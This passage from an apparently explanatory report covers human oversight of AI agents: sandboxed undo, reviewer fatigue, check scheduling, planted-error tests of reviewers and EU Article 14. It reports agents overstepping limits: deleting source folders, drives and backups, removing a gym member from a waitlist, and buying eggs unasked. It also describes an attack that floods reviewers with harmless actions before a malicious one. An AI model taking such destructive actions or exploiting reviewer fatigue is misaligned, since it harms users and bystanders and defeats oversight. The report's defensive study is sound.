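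The researchers tested this with 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly damaged files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the damage as normal. In one, it noticed that a script had deleted the project's source folder but treated this as part of publishing the program. The original files were still safe because YoloFS hadn't applied the changes. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user about the other.

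The experiment can't show whether a person would have rejected the changes in those three tasks, because software simulated the user. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing folder was easy to spot. After a long session with hundreds of changed files, people might approve the final list as carelessly as they approve prompts.

YoloFS also reduced interruptions on 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the user had to respond 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. Codex with its own sandbox completed every task and also needed 0.4 responses per task, so YoloFS had no advantage over it in reducing interruptions. These counts include only responses the agent needed to continue, not the final review.

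### What undo can't reverse

YoloFS can delay changes to files on the user's computer, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent or make a leaked secret private again. Changing a leaked password prevents further use of it but doesn't recover anything the thief has already copied. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In the February study, Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four that nobody can undo. A model classified each action on its own, sometimes without information about whether the user had a backup.

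Whether a deletion can be undone often depends on how the agent carries it out. A user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files, and it erased an entire section of the drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because its agent had a login token that could delete both. A backup stored where that token didn't work would have survived.

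An agent's actions can affect people who never used it. While exploring a gym's booking system, one agent removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. At an Australian telecommunications company, an automated system kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Ending the program couldn't recover the hours the technicians had already lost.

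Products can make more actions reversible by delaying the final step. An agent can move files to the trash instead of erasing them, save an email as a draft, or fill a shopping basket without paying. A journalist once asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the agent had been able to search but not buy, he would have received a list of prices.

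## Deciding when to ask and testing whether review works

People can't easily take back a payment or a sent email, so it makes sense to have someone check such actions first. But a person can check only so many requests carefully, and each unnecessary one uses up attention they may need later.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this limit for coding agents. In the model, software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold, and sends the rest to a person. As requests add up, the person becomes less likely to stop a dangerous action.

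The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, which Turan calls the reviewer's capacity. Each review beyond that lowers reliability by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20% and stays there. In symbols:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is reliability, ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the capacity. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 100% at the 25th review, 80% at the 35th, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

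A dangerous action gets through if it scores too low for review or if the reviewer misses it. Lowering the score threshold for review lets fewer dangerous actions skip it, but the reviewer then misses more because there are more requests to check. Turan tried a range of thresholds and chose the one that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

The simulation used 125 actions that Turan made difficult on purpose and labelled by hand. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a small Anthropic model scored the rest.

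| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Danger that got through at that share | Danger that got through when the person reviewed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was worse in all three cases because of reviewer fatigue. Reviewing almost everything was the best policy in a separate calculation, which assumed that the reviewer never tired and that the worst misses counted 50 times as much as an unnecessary request.

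Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation can't show that real reviewers behave this way. The percentages are also a poor guide for ordinary work. Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, a far higher share than most agents would propose, and 52 of those only needed a person's approval, which an attentive reviewer might rightly give. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers by taking a break.

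The model is more useful for showing that harmless requests use up a reviewer's capacity. An attacker could exploit this by making an agent propose many harmless actions before a malicious one. In another simulation, a strict policy sent 88% of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. After 50 harmless actions, the malicious one got through 40% of the time. A policy that sent only 26% of harmless actions for review blocked the malicious action until about 100 harmless ones came before it. The second policy works only if the malicious action scores high enough to be reviewed.

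No threshold will suit everyone, because people disagree about risk. Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe.

### When more review stops fewer dangerous actions

In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers detected 17% of dangerous actions that appeared early in a session and 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, a person reviewing ten sessions with one dangerous action each would stop an average of 1.7 if all the actions appeared early, and 0.5 if they all appeared after 50 or more prompts.

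A company could show people fewer prompts by having software allow low-risk actions automatically, so that reviewers are still alert when a dangerous action appears. But the software will sometimes allow a dangerous action without asking. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Dangerous actions the person sees | Detection rate | Average number stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10 | 5% | 0.50 |
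| Review a short list chosen by good software | 8 | 17% | 1.36 |
| Review a short list chosen by poor software | 2 | 17% | 0.34 |

The short list does better if it includes at least three of the ten dangerous actions. Extra prompts reduce protection when they make people miss more dangerous actions than the prompts reveal. This example assumes that the number of prompts caused the lower detection rate, which Anthropic's experiment didn't establish.

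Even the best of these policies lets through more than eight of the ten dangerous actions, so choosing better moments for human review can't replace a sandbox or an automated reviewer.

### Fewer questions at better moments

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends asking for human decisions at set points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It recommends relaxing these requirements only for agents that have proved reliable.

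Software can also combine several questions into one. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tracks which information comes from trusted sources. It asks for approval only when it can't establish that an action follows the security policy. If a user asks it to complete ten tasks listed in an email from an untrusted source, the user can endorse the email once as trustworthy instead of approving each task.

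In a standard test, the agent cut human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier system of the same kind. The test counted interventions and assumed people would approve them. It didn't measure how well people would judge the email, and a careless endorsement would cover all ten tasks.

The timing of checks within a task also matters. Many agents ask users to check their work only at the end, when an early mistake may already have made the later steps wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people deal with such mistakes. Participants usually checked whether the result was right, read through the steps for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

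The researchers then developed a method for scheduling checks that minimises the total time. It needs estimates of how likely the agent is to get each step right and how long it takes to confirm a result, inspect a step and redo one. For each possible next check, the method adds up:

- the time the check takes
- the expected time to finish the task if everything so far is right
- the expected time to find and repair an error and then finish the task, weighted by how likely the first error is at each step

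The calculation works backwards from the end of the task, finding for each point the next check that gives the shortest expected remaining time. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing ten steps without an error, so a check partway through is often worthwhile.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents as they filled a shopping basket, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened tasks by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the scheduled checks.

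The saving would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent. Every trial in the time comparison contained an error, but at the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have had none, and extra checks would only have added time to those tasks. The experiment also didn't compare the schedule with a simpler one, such as a single check halfway through, so it can't show that calculating the schedule is worth the effort.

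The scheduling method took only time into account. Participants could fix every mistake by having the agent redo some steps, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone that way. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after an irreversible action, it is notifying the user rather than giving them control. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. These checks should come before the action, and the scheduling method can set the timing of the others.

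### Giving a reason before approving

A well-timed prompt does not help if the user clicks "allow" without thinking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes moments, a prompt could also ask, "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

For a supplier payment, the reviewer might write, "The account number matches last month's invoice." To write that honestly, they would have to look at the invoice.

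Mitchell and colleagues didn't test the proposal or measure how long it would take. If typing each reason took 20 seconds, 50 prompts would add almost 17 minutes, so the method seems practical only for a few important decisions. People might also start typing "looks fine" every time.

Some experimental support comes from a different setting, in which an AI advises people on decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several designs that made people think analytically about the advice. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations of its advice did. However, people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, so they may do less for reviewers who most want to get through the prompts quickly.

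### Testing reviewers with planted errors

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends testing reviewers with planted errors. An organisation can use proposals that are clearly wrong but harmless, and block them before they take effect. For example, a payment agent could propose paying a real invoice to the wrong account, and software would stop the payment even if the reviewer approved it.

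The test also needs correct proposals, including some that look unusual, to measure how often reviewers reject them. The table shows invented results for ten reviewers who each saw one planted error a week.

| Measure | First eight weeks | Next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors rejected (detection rate) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Correct proposals rejected (false-rejection rate) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
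| Median decision time | 25 s | 9 s |

The reviewers became faster and rejected fewer correct proposals, but they also missed more errors, so they had probably become more lenient rather than more skilled. With only 20 planted errors in each period, the same change in detection could easily be due to chance.

Decision time alone is hard to interpret, because an experienced reviewer may be both quick and accurate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend longer on more complex actions and ask for more information when the stakes rise. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also recommends measuring mental effort, the quality of people's interventions and whether they recover from the problem. For example, a reviewer may spot a wrong account number but replace it with another wrong one, and so fail to prevent the loss.

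Planted errors should be rare, as dangerous actions are in ordinary work. Some should appear late in a long session, and the organisation should repeat the test after several weeks, when reviewers have become familiar with the prompts. The organisation should reveal each planted error soon after the reviewer responds, because a reviewer who catches a false account number might otherwise start investigating a fraud that never happened.

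Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees. Reviewers might then try to improve their scores rather than their reviews, for example by waiting before they click. It would be better to use poor results to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers or redesign the prompt. If detection stays low, the organisation shouldn't count human approval as a strong safeguard.

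### Feeling in control

A survey of reviewers can't replace these tests, because people can feel in control while approving overreach. This happened to participants with their own rules in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tested a display that raised confidence more than accuracy.

Satisfaction also can't show that people catch dangerous actions. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 83% of participants agreed that the scheduled checks helped prevent harmful errors, but the experiment measured time rather than harm. A company that chose designs by popularity might also reject the ones in *To Trust or to Think*, which reduced overreliance. Satisfaction still matters, because people may turn off a control they dislike.

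### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems to allow it. The legal text in INNOQ's *Article 14* specifies that people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, using suitable interface tools.

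The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for problems and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

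None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Many everyday agents, including most coding agents, will probably fall outside Article 14, because whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use rather than its ability to act.

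Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate, so companies will have to work out how to show that their oversight works. Training people about overreliance is unlikely to be enough, because the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed who were more concerned about risks weren't consistently more careful when approving actions. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be better evidence than a record of completed training.
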